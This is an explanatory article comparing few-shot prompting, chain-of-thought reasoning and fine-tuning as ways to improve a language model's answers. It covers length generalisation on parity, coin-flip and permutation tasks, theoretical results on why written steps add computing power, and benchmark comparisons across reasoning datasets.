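# Chain-of-thought, few-shot prompting and fine-tuning compared as ways to get better answers from the same model

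## The three methods and what each changes

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Software builds an answer of any length by repeatedly drawing a token from those probabilities, adding it to the text and running the network again. The probabilities depend on the network's weights, billions of numbers adjusted to fit a large body of text during pre-training, the long first round of training.

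Few-shot prompting, chain of thought and fine-tuning can all raise the same model's score on the same test, but they act on different parts of the computation. Few-shot prompting puts solved examples before the question. Chain of thought has the model write out intermediate reasoning before its answer. Fine-tuning trains the model's weights further.

### Added text, changed weights, written reasoning

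Here x is the question, φ is any other text in the prompt (instructions, examples, documents) and θ is the model's weights. The model draws its output y from a distribution p(y | φ, x; θ). In direct answering, y is only the answer. If φ contains no examples, the setting is called "zero-shot".

Few-shot prompting adds solved examples to the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested the 175-billion-parameter model GPT-3 by placing examples ahead of each question, usually 10 to 100 of them, which was how many fitted in its window of 2,048 tokens. The examples are input to the computation of every later token, but they have no effect on a new prompt that omits them. Researchers call what a model picks up this way in-context learning, a term that covers documents as well as examples. The textbook *Foundations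 of Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as a way to activate knowledge from pre-training. Brown and colleagues chose terms that leave open whether the model learns a task from the examples or recognises one from its training, and rival theories of the mechanism start from that question.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, θ. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect questions with good answers, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of them, and an optimiser adjusts θ to lower the average of −log p(y | x; θ), which makes those answers more probable. Reinforcement learning instead uses scores on the model's own answers to make the better ones more probable. In both cases, the prompt doesn't contain the training examples at test time, and φ can be empty.

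Chain of thought leaves the weights alone and puts new text z between the question and the answer. The model draws z first, and z then becomes part of the input from which it draws the answer a. The chance of a given answer is therefore a sum over every chain of thought the model might have written:

p(a | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · p(a | x, z)

with φ and θ held constant and left out for brevity. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, point out that this differs from the probability of a straight after x, even though one network produces both. Some invented numbers make the difference concrete. Suppose a model answers a sum correctly 30% of the time when it answers at once. Suppose also that it writes a sound chain 80% of the time and then gets the answer right in 99% of cases, and that after an unsound chain it is right in 5%. The total is 0.8 × 0.99 +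 0.2 × 0.05, or about 80%. Make the sound chains rare and the same formula gives a loss.

There are far too many possible chains to compute the whole sum. Sampling one chain and taking its answer gives a single draw from the distribution over answers. Sampling many chains and taking the most common final answer estimates which answer *a* has the largest total. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, report that this voting raised the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM from 43.0% to 70.1% on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems.

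According to *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023), generating the reasoning z first helps when going straight from question to answer is harder to model than going from question to reasoning and then from reasoning to answer. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021), which calls the written steps a scratchpad, gives a more mechanical explanation. A transformer, the standard design of these networks, has a fixed number of layers, so it does a fixed amount of computation before it produces a token, however hard the problem. Writing out steps gives the model more passes through the network before it answers. The steps also serve as memory, since the model can read back intermediate results that it would otherwise have to carry in its internal activations.

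Extra computation alone doesn't seem to be enough to improve answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) prompted models to replace their reasoning with a row of dots as long as the equation the problem needed. The models scored about the same as when they answered directly. They also scored about the same when they wrote their reasoning after the answer, too late to influence it. Neither model had been trained to use the dots, so the test covers only prompting, but within that limit the content of the reasoning matters as well as its length.

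### One sum, three ways

The example here, 29 + 57, comes from Nye and colleagues. θ₀ denotes the model's weights before fine-tuning and θ′ the weights after.

| Method | Prompt | Weights | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 29 + 57 | θ₀ | a number, at once |
| Few-shot prompting | a few solved sums, such as 14 + 38 = 52, then 29 + 57 | θ₀ | a number, at once, in the format of the examples |
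| Chain of thought | 29 + 57, with an instruction to work step by step | θ₀ | 9 + 7 is 16, write 6 and carry 1; 2 + 5 + 1 is 8; 86 |
| Fine-tuning | 29 + 57 | θ′, after training on many solved sums | a number, at once |

The three methods can be used together. Hüyük, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in an appendix to *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback* that prompting modifies the input, fine-tuning modifies the model, and the two are largely independent.

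Wei and colleagues combined examples with reasoning. In one of their illustrations, a cafeteria starts with 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more, and the model has to work out how many it has. When the prompt includes a solved example about tennis balls that gives only the final number, the model outputs 27. When the same example also spells out its two steps of arithmetic, the model writes two steps of its own and gets the correct answer, 9. Both are few-shot prompts, and they differ only in the chain of thought.

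Nye and colleagues combined fine-tuning with reasoning. They trained models of up to a billion parameters on 100,000 addition problems with numbers of one to eight digits. The models that trained on worked steps mastered the task once they were large enough, but none that trained only on answers did.

The written steps don't have to come from a person. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) starts with questions that have known answers but no written reasoning, and trains the model to raise the probability of the right answer, summed over possible reasoning chains z. The gradient weights each chain by its probability given the question and the right answer, so chains that lead to the right answer become more common.

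### In what sense the model is fixed

For a fair comparison, "the same model" has to mean the same starting point, the base model with weights θ₀. Few-shot prompting and chain of thought use θ₀ directly, while fine-tuning produces a changed copy, θ′, and leaves the original intact. Wei and colleagues stress that one set of weights can therefore serve any number of tasks through prompts, whereas traditional fine-tuning requires a separate copy for each task.

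Published comparisons don't always use the same model. Nye and colleagues also had models evaluate polynomials such as −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1. With four examples in the prompt, accuracy was 8.8% for direct answers and 20.1% with a scratchpad. With fine-tuning, it was 31.8% and 50.7%. Each pair isolates the effect of written steps, but the difference between prompting and fine-tuning also reflects model size, because the prompted model had 137 billion parameters and the fine-tuned one 8 billion. This mismatch probably understates the effect of fine-tuning, since the smaller model was more accurate.

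### From GPT-3 to reasoning models

Before 2020, the usual way to get a language model to do a task was to fine-tune it on that task. Brown and colleagues showed with GPT-3 that a large enough model could sometimes match fine-tuned systems from a handful of examples in the prompt. Scratchpads, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, followed in December 2021. In 2022 Wei and colleagues added written reasoning to few-shot examples and found that it helped only models of roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and did worse than when they answered directly. A few months later Kojima and colleagues replaced the examples with one sentence, "Let's think step by step", and got large gains on arithmetic. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 appeared in 2024, followed by DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025. Their training makes them write long chains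 of thought without being asked, so an experimenter who wants a direct answer for comparison has to suppress the reasoning.

### Eliciting and teaching

A method that raises a model's score may have brought out an ability the model already had, usually called elicitation, or given it a new one, usually called teaching (some authors write "creation"). The score alone isn't enough to tell which happened. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, note that a latent ability and an absent one can look identical before training, since the model fails the test in both cases.

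Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, classify training by how it changes the answers a model can practically produce within a finite number of samples. The limit on samples is necessary because a language model gives nearly every string some tiny probability, so almost no answer is strictly impossible. Training is elicitation if it makes answers the base model could already reach more frequent, and creation if it brings new ones within reach. Li and Liu reject sorting the methods themselves into these categories, with supervised fine-tuning as imitation and reinforcement learning as discovery. Supervised fine-tuning on solutions from a stronger model may create capability, while reinforcement learning that stays close to the base model may only elicit it.

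A model may be able to reach an answer without doing so reliably. If it solves a problem in 2% of its attempts, a single try will almost always fail, yet at least one of 100 tries succeeds with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, about 87%. Researchers measure success over repeated tries with pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k sampled answers solves. Training that raises the success rate on such a problem from 2% to 90% greatly improves the one-try score, but it only makes an existing behaviour more common. A weakness of defining reachability this way is that it depends on how many samples a laboratory can draw. An answer that turns up once in a million samples is within reach for only some laboratories, and Li and Liu accept that their boundary is relative in this way.

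Donoway and colleagues propose measuring, in bits, how much usable information training moves from the data into the weights. They estimate this by taking the model's loss on each example just before it trains on that example, subtracting the finished model's average loss on fresh examples, and adding up the differences over the training set. Training should need to add only a little information to bring out a latent ability, and more to teach one the model lacks. Because they develop the measure through proofs and toy models, it is a more precise definition than Li and Liu's, but it requires the training record as well as the test scores.

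The distinction is less clear for prompts. A bare instruction to think step by step contains no information about the task, so anything it brings out was already in θ₀. Examples and documents do contain information, and a model that answers from a document in its prompt may be using a fact that was never in its weights.

### Four ways a test question can differ

If one of the methods works on the questions its designers tried, how much it helps with other questions depends on what people ask. A test question can differ from the examples in four ways.

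A new question can relate to the training examples in four ways, of which only the first is in-distribution. It can be another instance of the same type, such as 34 + 48 after training on other two-digit sums. It can be a longer instance, such as a ten-digit sum after training on eight digits or, in an example from *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025), counting the rectangles inside a twelve-sided polygon after practice on an eight-sided one. It can require combining known facts in a new way or using them in a new direction. Sun and colleagues train a model on common factors of integers and, separately, on roots of polynomials, then ask for the common factor of two polynomials. A change of direction would be telling a model the name of someone's mother, then asking for the name of that woman's child. Finally, the question can be of a new type that needs a method the examples never used.

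Success on new instances of the same type is weak evidence about the other three, because many different procedures give the same answers on those instances. A model that has learned to carry digits can get the same score on short sums as one that has learned many patterns specific to short sums. Hüyük and colleagues argue that, for reasoning in general, testing on held-out questions from the same task can't distinguish a model that learned to reason from one that recalls its demonstrations. They apply this argument equally to worked examples in a prompt and to fine-tuning.

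In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) bound the expected loss on test questions by the loss on the training questions, plus a small term for sample size, plus 2BΔ. B is the largest possible loss, and Δ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the two sets of questions differ in distribution. For new questions of the same type, Δ is 0 and the bound is useful. Eight-digit and ten-digit sums have no questions in common, so Δ is 1. The bound is then higher than the largest possible loss, so it guarantees nothing. The model may still do well on the longer sums, but its score on the shorter ones doesn't assure this.

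Zhao and colleagues trained small models from scratch on letter puzzles built from two operations. One moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet (APPLE becomes NCCYR) and the other rotates the string by one position (APPLE becomes PPLEA). On pairs of operations from training, the models got both the chain of thought and the answer right every time. In one test, the models had trained on three of the four possible pairs and were tested on the fourth, rotating twice. They got the intermediate step right every time but the final answer right in only 0.01% of cases. They scored zero on puzzles with an operation they hadn't trained on. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three and five letters, often adding or dropping letters to produce four.

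These models were trained only on the puzzles, whereas a large pre-trained model has learned far more that it can apply to a new question. Zhao and colleagues found similar trends after fine-tuning models of 8 and 14 billion parameters, but on the same artificial puzzles. In *OMEGA*, which is closer to ordinary use, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned pre-trained Qwen models on mathematics. They saw notable gains on harder instances of practised problems, limited gains on new combinations, and little or no gain on problems that called for a new strategy. Prompts have the same weakness to some degree. Kojima and colleagues found that worked examples help much less when they come from a different type of question than the test.

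The failures can also take little data to repair. Zhao and colleagues found that models quickly learned the unfamiliar operation when examples of it made up about 0.015% of the training data.

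## Coin-flip puzzles and programs longer than the examples

Length is the easiest difference between test questions and examples to study, because an experimenter can add one step at a time and hold everything else fixed. Researchers use the term "length generalisation" for success on problems longer than those a model has practised. It matters because real collections of proofs and worked solutions contain few long ones, so models often have to extrapolate from short problems. *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses length to compare fine-tuning, few-shot prompting and written steps, separately and together.

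### Two tasks and six combinations

Both tasks require a model to keep track of something that changes. In the parity task, the model has to decide whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of 1s. The string 0 1 1 0 1 contains three, so the answer is odd. One reliable procedure is to read from left to right and flip a remembered bit at every 1, which works for strings of any length.

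In Boolean variable assignment, the model gets a short Python program whose variables are all True or False and must give the final value of one of them. A program might set k to True and l to False, replace k with "k and l", and then replace k with "not k". The value of k goes from True to False and back to True.

Anil and colleagues fine-tuned models from Google's LaMDA family with 244 million, 422 million, 1 billion and 64 billion parameters. For parity, they trained on a million strings of up to about 20 bits and tested on strings of up to 40. For programs, they trained on 1.5 million examples with 3 to 8 operations and tested on programs with up to 19.

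For prompting, they used a LaMDA model with 128 billion parameters, without changing its weights. They rewrote parity as a story about a coin that starts heads up, with a numbered list of people who each flip it or don't. The worked examples in the prompt track the coin after each person, with steps such as "After Williams flips, coin turns to tails". These examples covered only three or four people, while the test questions went up to 20. Wei and colleagues had used coin puzzles earlier, but with at most four flips. Their written steps counted the flips and then checked whether the total was even.

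The table gives the overall pattern across both tasks.

| Method | Practised lengths | Longer problems | Improves with model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | near-perfect | poor | no |
| Few-shot prompting | poor | poor | no |
| Fine-tuning + few-shot prompting | near-perfect | poor | no |
| Fine-tuning + chain of thought | near-perfect | poor | no |
| Few-shot prompting + chain of thought | moderate | moderate | yes |
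| All three | near-perfect | near-perfect, but only on some tasks | yes |

No method worked on longer problems unless the prompt contained worked examples with written steps. Fine-tuning a larger model didn't help. The model with 64 billion parameters failed on problems longer than its training examples in much the same way as the one with 244 million.

Anil and colleagues conclude that a model can learn some skills better from a prompt than from fine-tuning, even with unlimited training data. Much of their comparison is weak support for such a strong claim, because it uses different models and different text. Most of the fine-tuned models received bare bits, while the prompted one received English sentences about coins. But they also fine-tuned a model on the coin stories, with written steps. It beat the unchanged model on short stories and did worse on long ones, so the difference in text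 can't be the whole explanation.

All three methods can be combined by fine-tuning the model on prompts that contain worked examples. On the coin-flip puzzles, this combination beat the unchanged model at both short and long lengths. On the programs, it extrapolated to longer lengths no better than fine-tuning without examples in the prompts.

Anil and colleagues suspect that the results differed because the unchanged model was already better at one task than the other. It could already follow long coin stories, so training only had to make it more reliable. It was much weaker on long programs, so training had to teach the skill, and the model learned it only for lengths close to those it had practised. To check this, they rewrote the coin puzzles in a format that the unchanged model handled badly, and fine-tuning with examples then failed on longer puzzles too. They ran this check on only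 one task and call the explanation a hypothesis. If they are right, fine-tuning preserves a model's existing ability to handle longer problems, but a new skill it teaches may not extend beyond the training data.

### The shortcut behind a perfect score

A model can score near-perfectly on 20-bit strings without tracking a running parity. To see what the models had learned, Anil and colleagues fixed every string at 30 bits and varied only the number of ones. They trained the models on strings with between 10 and 20 ones. Accuracy was 100% within that range and, on average, no better than guessing outside it.

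This suggests that the models count all the 1s at once and map each total to an answer. Such a model has an answer for totals of 14 and 15 but not for 23. Counting is easy for a transformer because attention, which gathers information from other positions, can pool a whole string in one operation.

They found something similar with programs. They trained a 422-million-parameter model on the same programs with the lines in random order, which makes the programs impossible to run. On programs longer than those in training, it did about as well as the models trained on intact ones, so having the lines in the correct order barely helped the fine-tuned models at those lengths.

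Performance at those lengths also did not predict performance on longer strings. Training runs with the same architecture and data, and about the same loss, differed widely on long strings depending on settings such as the learning rate.

Writing out the steps should prevent the counting shortcut, since the model has to write the running parity after every bit. For 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 1 it writes 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 0, and the last digit is the answer. After fine-tuning on this format, the models still failed on longer strings, and they made mistakes even in the first few steps, at positions they had been trained on many times.

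The individual steps were no harder than before, so the models were probably failing to find the right bit to read. Anil and colleagues tested this by hiding everything from the models except the next input bit and the last running parity, and the models then extrapolated perfectly. Padding the strings with blanks, so that short and long ones had the same number of tokens, helped only somewhat.

Each line of a coin story has its own number and name, and the written step repeats both. The model can therefore find its place by matching text instead of working out how far back to look. This probably accounts for part of the coin stories' advantage.

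### How small errors add up

Once a model writes the right kind of step, the number of steps it can complete correctly depends on how often a step goes wrong. Suppose each step has an independent 1% chance of error. A 20-step chain is then correct with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

The final parity is right slightly more often than that, because a second error undoes the first. The answer is correct whenever the number of errors is even, which has probability

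(1 + (1 − 2 × 0.01)²⁰) / 2 = (1 + 0.98²⁰) / 2 ≈ 83%.

The gap between the share of right answers and the share of error-free chains grows with length. At 100 steps, only 37% of chains are free of errors, but 57% of answers are right, compared with 50% from guessing. A test that checks only final answers therefore overstates how often long parity chains are free of errors.

This arithmetic assumes a constant error rate per step. Anil and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly constant for the 128-billion-parameter model after they fine-tuned it on prompts with worked coin stories. When they fine-tuned with written steps but no examples in the prompt, the rate jumped as soon as the string was longer than those in training. Halving a constant error rate doubles the length at which 82% of chains are flawless, but if the rate jumps beyond the training length, better accuracy on short strings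 doesn't improve accuracy on long ones.

### Why written steps add computing power

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) put in mathematical form Nye and colleagues' point that written steps give a network of fixed depth more passes before it answers. A wider network does more at once but no more in sequence, whereas a token that the model writes and reads back carries the result of a whole pass into the first layer of the next. Their paper, *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, describes this as an increase in the network's effective depth, in proportion to the number of steps it writes.

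They prove that this matters for two ordinary tasks, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving sets of linear equations, both modulo a prime number to avoid rounding. A network of fixed depth would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem to answer directly. If it writes out the steps in normal mathematical notation, a network with five layers and constant width can evaluate the expressions, and four layers are enough for the equations.

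The impossibility half of this result assumes that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, which is widely accepted but unproved. TC⁰ is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits of constant depth and polynomial size whose gates can take majority votes over many inputs. NC¹ is the class for circuits that have simpler gates but whose depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length.

The benefit of intermediate steps depends on how many the model takes. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) analyses this for an input of length n. With about log n steps, the model gains little, and Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete reasoning problem that so few steps would help with. With a number of steps proportional to n, it can simulate any finite-state machine, a device that reads its input once and has a fixed set of internal states, such as the heads and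 tails of a coin. With polynomially many steps, it can solve exactly the problems that a conventional computer solves in polynomial time. These constructions use slightly idealised transformers, and Merrill and Sabharwal caution that so many passes through a large model are probably impractical.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) show in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer can evaluate a circuit of T logic gates by writing T tokens, one for the output of each gate.

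Li and colleagues also trained small transformers to test whether written steps help only because they give a model more correct intermediate results to learn from than answers alone would. In one condition, they supplied every intermediate result as a training target but didn't let the model read those results back. On a task about rearranging five objects, these models did badly. Only models that wrote the results down and read them back solved it well, so the benefit came from using the steps in the computation.

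### Hard to learn and impossible to express

Unlike parity, the task from that experiment, called composing permutations, depends on the order of the inputs. An example is a row of five cups with a list of instructions for rearranging them, where the question is which cup ends up in each place. Swapping the first two cups and then the second and third gives a different row from making the same swaps in reverse order. A tally of the instructions is therefore not enough to place the cups, whereas parity requires only the number of 1s.

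A transformer can express parity without written steps. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that this takes at least two layers and constructs a four-layer network that does it under fairly realistic assumptions. By contrast, if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, no transformer of fixed depth can compose permutations of five elements on inputs of every length without written steps. Parity also becomes impossible if the numbers inside the network have a fixed number of digits however long the input gets, because, as Li and colleagues show, the network eventually loses the ability to count.

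In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) trace models' trouble with parity to the fact that changing any one bit changes the answer. They prove that transformers with this property occupy a small, isolated region of the possible weight settings, where a slight change in the weights ruins the answers on long strings. The region is therefore hard to find in training, and a model that lands only near it can be right on short strings and wrong on long ones.

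*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) reports that a transformer with randomly chosen weights almost surely fails at parity once the strings are long enough. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) identifies multiplication and finding a median among the other tasks with the same sensitivity.

When a model writes out its steps, each new token depends only on the last running parity and the next bit. Hahn and Rofin trained models this way and found little of the fragility, even on strings of around 300 bits. Their proofs describe the limit of very long inputs and cover transformers that read in both directions, while most language models read only left to right.

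Written steps make parity easier to learn and the permutation task possible. Neither result guarantees that a given training run will find weights that work on longer problems, so the theory is compatible with the failures of Anil and colleagues' fine-tuned models.

The permutation result limits what fine-tuning can achieve by itself. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove bounds that hold for every transformer, however it was trained. If an experimenter replaces a model's chain with filler text before the model answers, only a constant number of passes contribute to the answer, so accuracy can't exceed the best that any fixed-depth circuit achieves. On a version of the permutation task with 60 possible answers, that maximum is 1 in 60, the same as guessing, once inputs are long enough.

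This held in their experiments, where small transformers trained to write the running result got every answer right at lengths of up to 128. With filler in place of the chain, they scored between 1.5% and 1.9%. Models trained with reinforcement learning showed the same pattern, scoring 71% to 80% with their chains and under 2% without them.

Without a chain, deeper networks could follow more permutations in a single pass, but only up to a limit. A network with two layers could follow about 8, one with four layers about 30, and one with eight layers about 110. Models that shortened the chain by writing down only some of the running results did no better than guessing.

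### Problems where the next step is a choice

An optimistic reading of the coin experiment is that the model learns a procedure from a few worked examples and can apply it to a problem of any size. Anil and colleagues describe templates that extend to arbitrary lengths, but their coin stories had at most 20 steps.

The coin stories are also a favourable case, because each line of the question determines the next step. In the block-stacking puzzle Blocksworld, by contrast, the model gets an arrangement of blocks and a goal, and has to plan a sequence of moves that leads from one to the other. Work on chain of thought in planning includes *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (2024) and *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025).

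*LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* reports that major models given worked examples tend to imitate their style but often reach wrong solutions. One reason it gives is that worked examples encourage a single line of steps, while a plan may require exploring several paths and backing out of some. The models also had trouble accurately tracking where the blocks were while carrying out a plan. The coin stories require the same kind of state tracking, so success with coins didn't carry over to a more complex state.

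Newer reasoning models can follow at least some large arrangements. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reproduces a summary of a Gemini model's reasoning in which the model works through a tower and lists seven blocks it must clear before moving the target block. This is a more careful procedure than imitating the style of an example, although a single summarised trace can't establish how often the model succeeds.

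A predictable next step isn't enough for a model to handle longer problems either. Zhao and colleagues' letter puzzles are as mechanical as coin flips, but their small models, trained from scratch, failed when the strings changed length. LaMDA had an advantage because it had already learned from ordinary text what flipping a coin does.

Yin and Wang (2025), in *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, also trained small models from scratch and got a more encouraging result. Their training data contained fragments of longer chains of quantities. One sequence might show that B is A plus 1, and another how C follows from B, with irrelevant letters mixed in. No training sequence contained a whole chain, and the models were tested on producing chains of 5, 10 or 15 letters.

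Without an example in the prompt, the models calculated the right value at each step when given the correct previous steps, but they almost never put the letters in the right order. One worked example showed the order, and accuracy on whole chains rose sharply. Adding more examples didn't raise accuracy further and sometimes lowered it. Performance also improved markedly once the fragments reached about 0.3 of the full chain's length.

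This suggests that the weights hold the individual steps and the prompt supplies their sequence. The LaMDA results fit this, since the model had already learned about coins and needed only the template of a solution from the prompt. But Yin and Wang's prompt examples were as long as their test questions, so their models went beyond only the length of their training data, which is easier than going beyond the length of the examples in the prompt.

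### Longer chains since 2025

Feng and colleagues had already reported in 2023 that models trained on step-by-step solutions generalised well to longer inputs. In their arithmetic task, each step copies out the whole expression with one operation completed. The model can write each line from the previous one, whereas the parity models had to find the right bit in the question. This format provides much of what Anil and colleagues had to create by hiding tokens, which plausibly explains the better result. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) adds theoretical support by proving that transformers can learn chains of thought that generalise to longer problems.

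Recent models' results on long chains vary widely by task. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) tested sixteen open-weight models on chains of up to 128 rules of the form "if this holds, then that holds". Most models scored at or near 100% even on the longest chains.

However, the correct answer to all of these questions was True, so a model that always answers True gets full marks. In another part of the benchmark, Islam and colleagues added a premise that contradicts the chain and counted only "Indeterminate" as correct. All seven instruction-tuned models, which had too little room to write out 128 steps, scored zero or almost zero, usually because they answered True. Their perfect scores on the long chains are therefore weak evidence that they followed the steps.

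The reasoning models could write at length, but some made mistakes on the longest chains. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 85%, and an 8-billion-parameter version scored 70%. Always answering True would have scored higher, so length caused some errors.

A guess is much less likely to be right in the permutation task of He and colleagues. They described the permutations as rotations of an object with 60 possible orientations, included a full table of what each rotation does, and asked for the final orientation. Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, was right 62% of the time after 4 rotations and 29% of the time after 8. With more than 8 rotations, no Qwen3 model they tested was right more than 7.5% of the time.

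If the error rate per step were constant, 62% of chains correct after 4 steps would mean 38% after 8 and 24% after 12. Measured accuracy fell faster, so the individual steps became less reliable as the problem grew. Some of the difficulty may come from looking up each rotation in a long table, which is a different skill from remembering the current orientation. Both studies used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so their scores don't show how the strongest models of 2026 perform.

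The same models also depend on their chains in ordinary mathematics. When He and colleagues replaced the chains with filler, the accuracy of four open reasoning models fell by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points on problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Shuffling the sentences of a chain lowered accuracy by at most 4.5 points, because the model could still find the sentence that gave the answer. With only the first half of each AIME chain, Qwen3-32B solved 33% of the problems, and in 38% of cases that half already contained the answer.

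## Step-by-step answers on twenty reasoning datasets

Besides coin flips and permutations, researchers have tested chain of thought on school mathematics, logic puzzles, exams, common sense and obscure facts. Chain-of-thought prompting produced large gains in mathematics and logic and small ones in most other areas, but later results from reasoning models have made this pattern less clear.

### The first results, in 2022

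Kojima and colleagues tested one model with and without examples, and with and without step-by-step reasoning. The model was text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The table gives its accuracy on GSM8K and on MultiArith, another set of arithmetic word problems that take several steps.

| Prompt | GSM8K | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|
| No examples, direct answer | 10.4% | 17.7% |
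| Eight examples, direct answer | 15.6% | 33.8% |
| No examples, "Let's think step by step" | 40.7% | 78.7% |
| Eight examples with written reasoning | 48.7% | 93.0% |

On GSM8K, eight examples with only answers raised accuracy by 5 points, while one sentence asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it by 30. Eight examples that included reasoning raised it by 38, so most of their benefit came from the reasoning.

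The larger PaLM model's score on GSM8K rose from 17.9% to 56.9% when Wei and colleagues added reasoning to the eight handwritten examples in its prompt. A fine-tuned GPT-3 scored 33%, or 55% with a verifier, a second model trained to pick out good solutions. Prompting therefore beat fine-tuning in this comparison, but PaLM has about three times as many parameters as GPT-3.

The gains disappeared on problems that take a single step. Wei and colleagues found very small improvements or losses on the easiest arithmetic set they tried. Kojima and colleagues saw accuracy fall from 68.8% to 64.6% on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life.

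One of Kojima and colleagues' results shows how much a gain can depend on the baseline. On StrategyQA, which asks yes-or-no questions such as whether a pear would sink in water, the step-by-step prompt raised measured accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8%. Guessing gives about 50%, so the 12.7% probably means the model often failed to answer in a form the scoring program could read. When they ended the prompt with "The answer is" instead, direct answering scored 54.3% and step-by-step answering 52.3%.

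### Where written steps helped

*To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) examined how far these gains extend. The team searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answering, in a total of 1,218 comparisons. The average gain from chain of thought was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with chain of thought and 56.1% without. Several of the other tasks where it did help contained some arithmetic or logic, such as a navigation puzzle that requires counting steps.

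Sprague and colleagues then ran 14 models on 20 datasets themselves, without examples in the prompt. They call a problem symbolic if there is a natural, widely accepted formal system for expressing it, such as arithmetic or first-order logic. They use "soft reasoning" for problems in everyday language that need more than a simple inference, such as working out who committed a murder in a short story.

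| Type of question | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | 22.6% | 50.2% | 27.6 |
| Symbolic | 45.2% | 56.1% | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | 4.2 |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3% | 60.3% | 2.0 |
| Commonsense | 74.8% | 75.7% | 0.9 |

The last three rows cover 13 datasets and 14 models, or 182 pairs of dataset and model. Sprague and colleagues found a statistically significant gain in 59 of these pairs. Of those 59, 26 were on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, or its harder successor, MMLU Pro.

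Up to 95% of the gain on MMLU came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's output. This is good evidence that steps help when the model calculates. It is less useful for deciding in advance which questions need steps, because the test depends partly on the model's output, and a model that calculates is likely to write an equals sign whatever the subject.

The averages also combine gains and losses. On soft reasoning, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each gained about 8 points, while the small Qwen 2 7B lost 5. The difference was larger on one dataset about assigning people to tasks, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 63.2% to 80.4% and Microsoft's Phi-3 Small fell from 61.6% to 47.2%. Steps therefore helped some of the strongest models of 2024 with these questions, even though the average gain was near zero.

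Adding worked examples hardly changed which datasets benefited from reasoning. Only the task-assignment dataset started to benefit, and Sprague and colleagues attribute this to its complicated final step, which examples make clearer. The gains were also similar in size with and without examples, except on some symbolic datasets.

Examples without reasoning have a modest effect. Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o-mini up to 300 solved examples and asked for direct answers on six datasets. Average accuracy was 74.5% with no examples, 76.9% with 100, 77.8% with 200 and 76.9% with 300. Choosing the five most similar examples for each question from a pool of 300 gave a similar 78.3%. With 200 test questions per dataset, differences this small are hard to distinguish from chance.

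### Making a plan and carrying it out

Solving a word problem involves two stages, planning and execution. Suppose Courtney counts 48 people at an event, but this overstates the true number by 20%. Planning means writing the equation, true number × 1.2 = 48, and execution means doing the arithmetic to get 40.

To find out which stage benefits from written steps, Sprague and colleagues had models write the plan as a Python program or, for logic problems, as a set of formulas. The model then gave its answer at once in one condition and worked through its plan step by step in another. In a third, a Python interpreter or an automated theorem prover carried out the plan. The researchers compared these conditions with direct answering and chain of thought on two sets of mathematics problems and two of logic problems.

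On many of the datasets, writing a plan and then answering immediately gave less than half of the gain. Models needed to write out the calculation to do well, especially in mathematics. But the external software beat written steps in most settings, even though a program it couldn't run counted as a wrong answer or, on multiple-choice questions, as a guess. Chain of thought therefore mainly helps a model carry out calculations that a conventional program does better.

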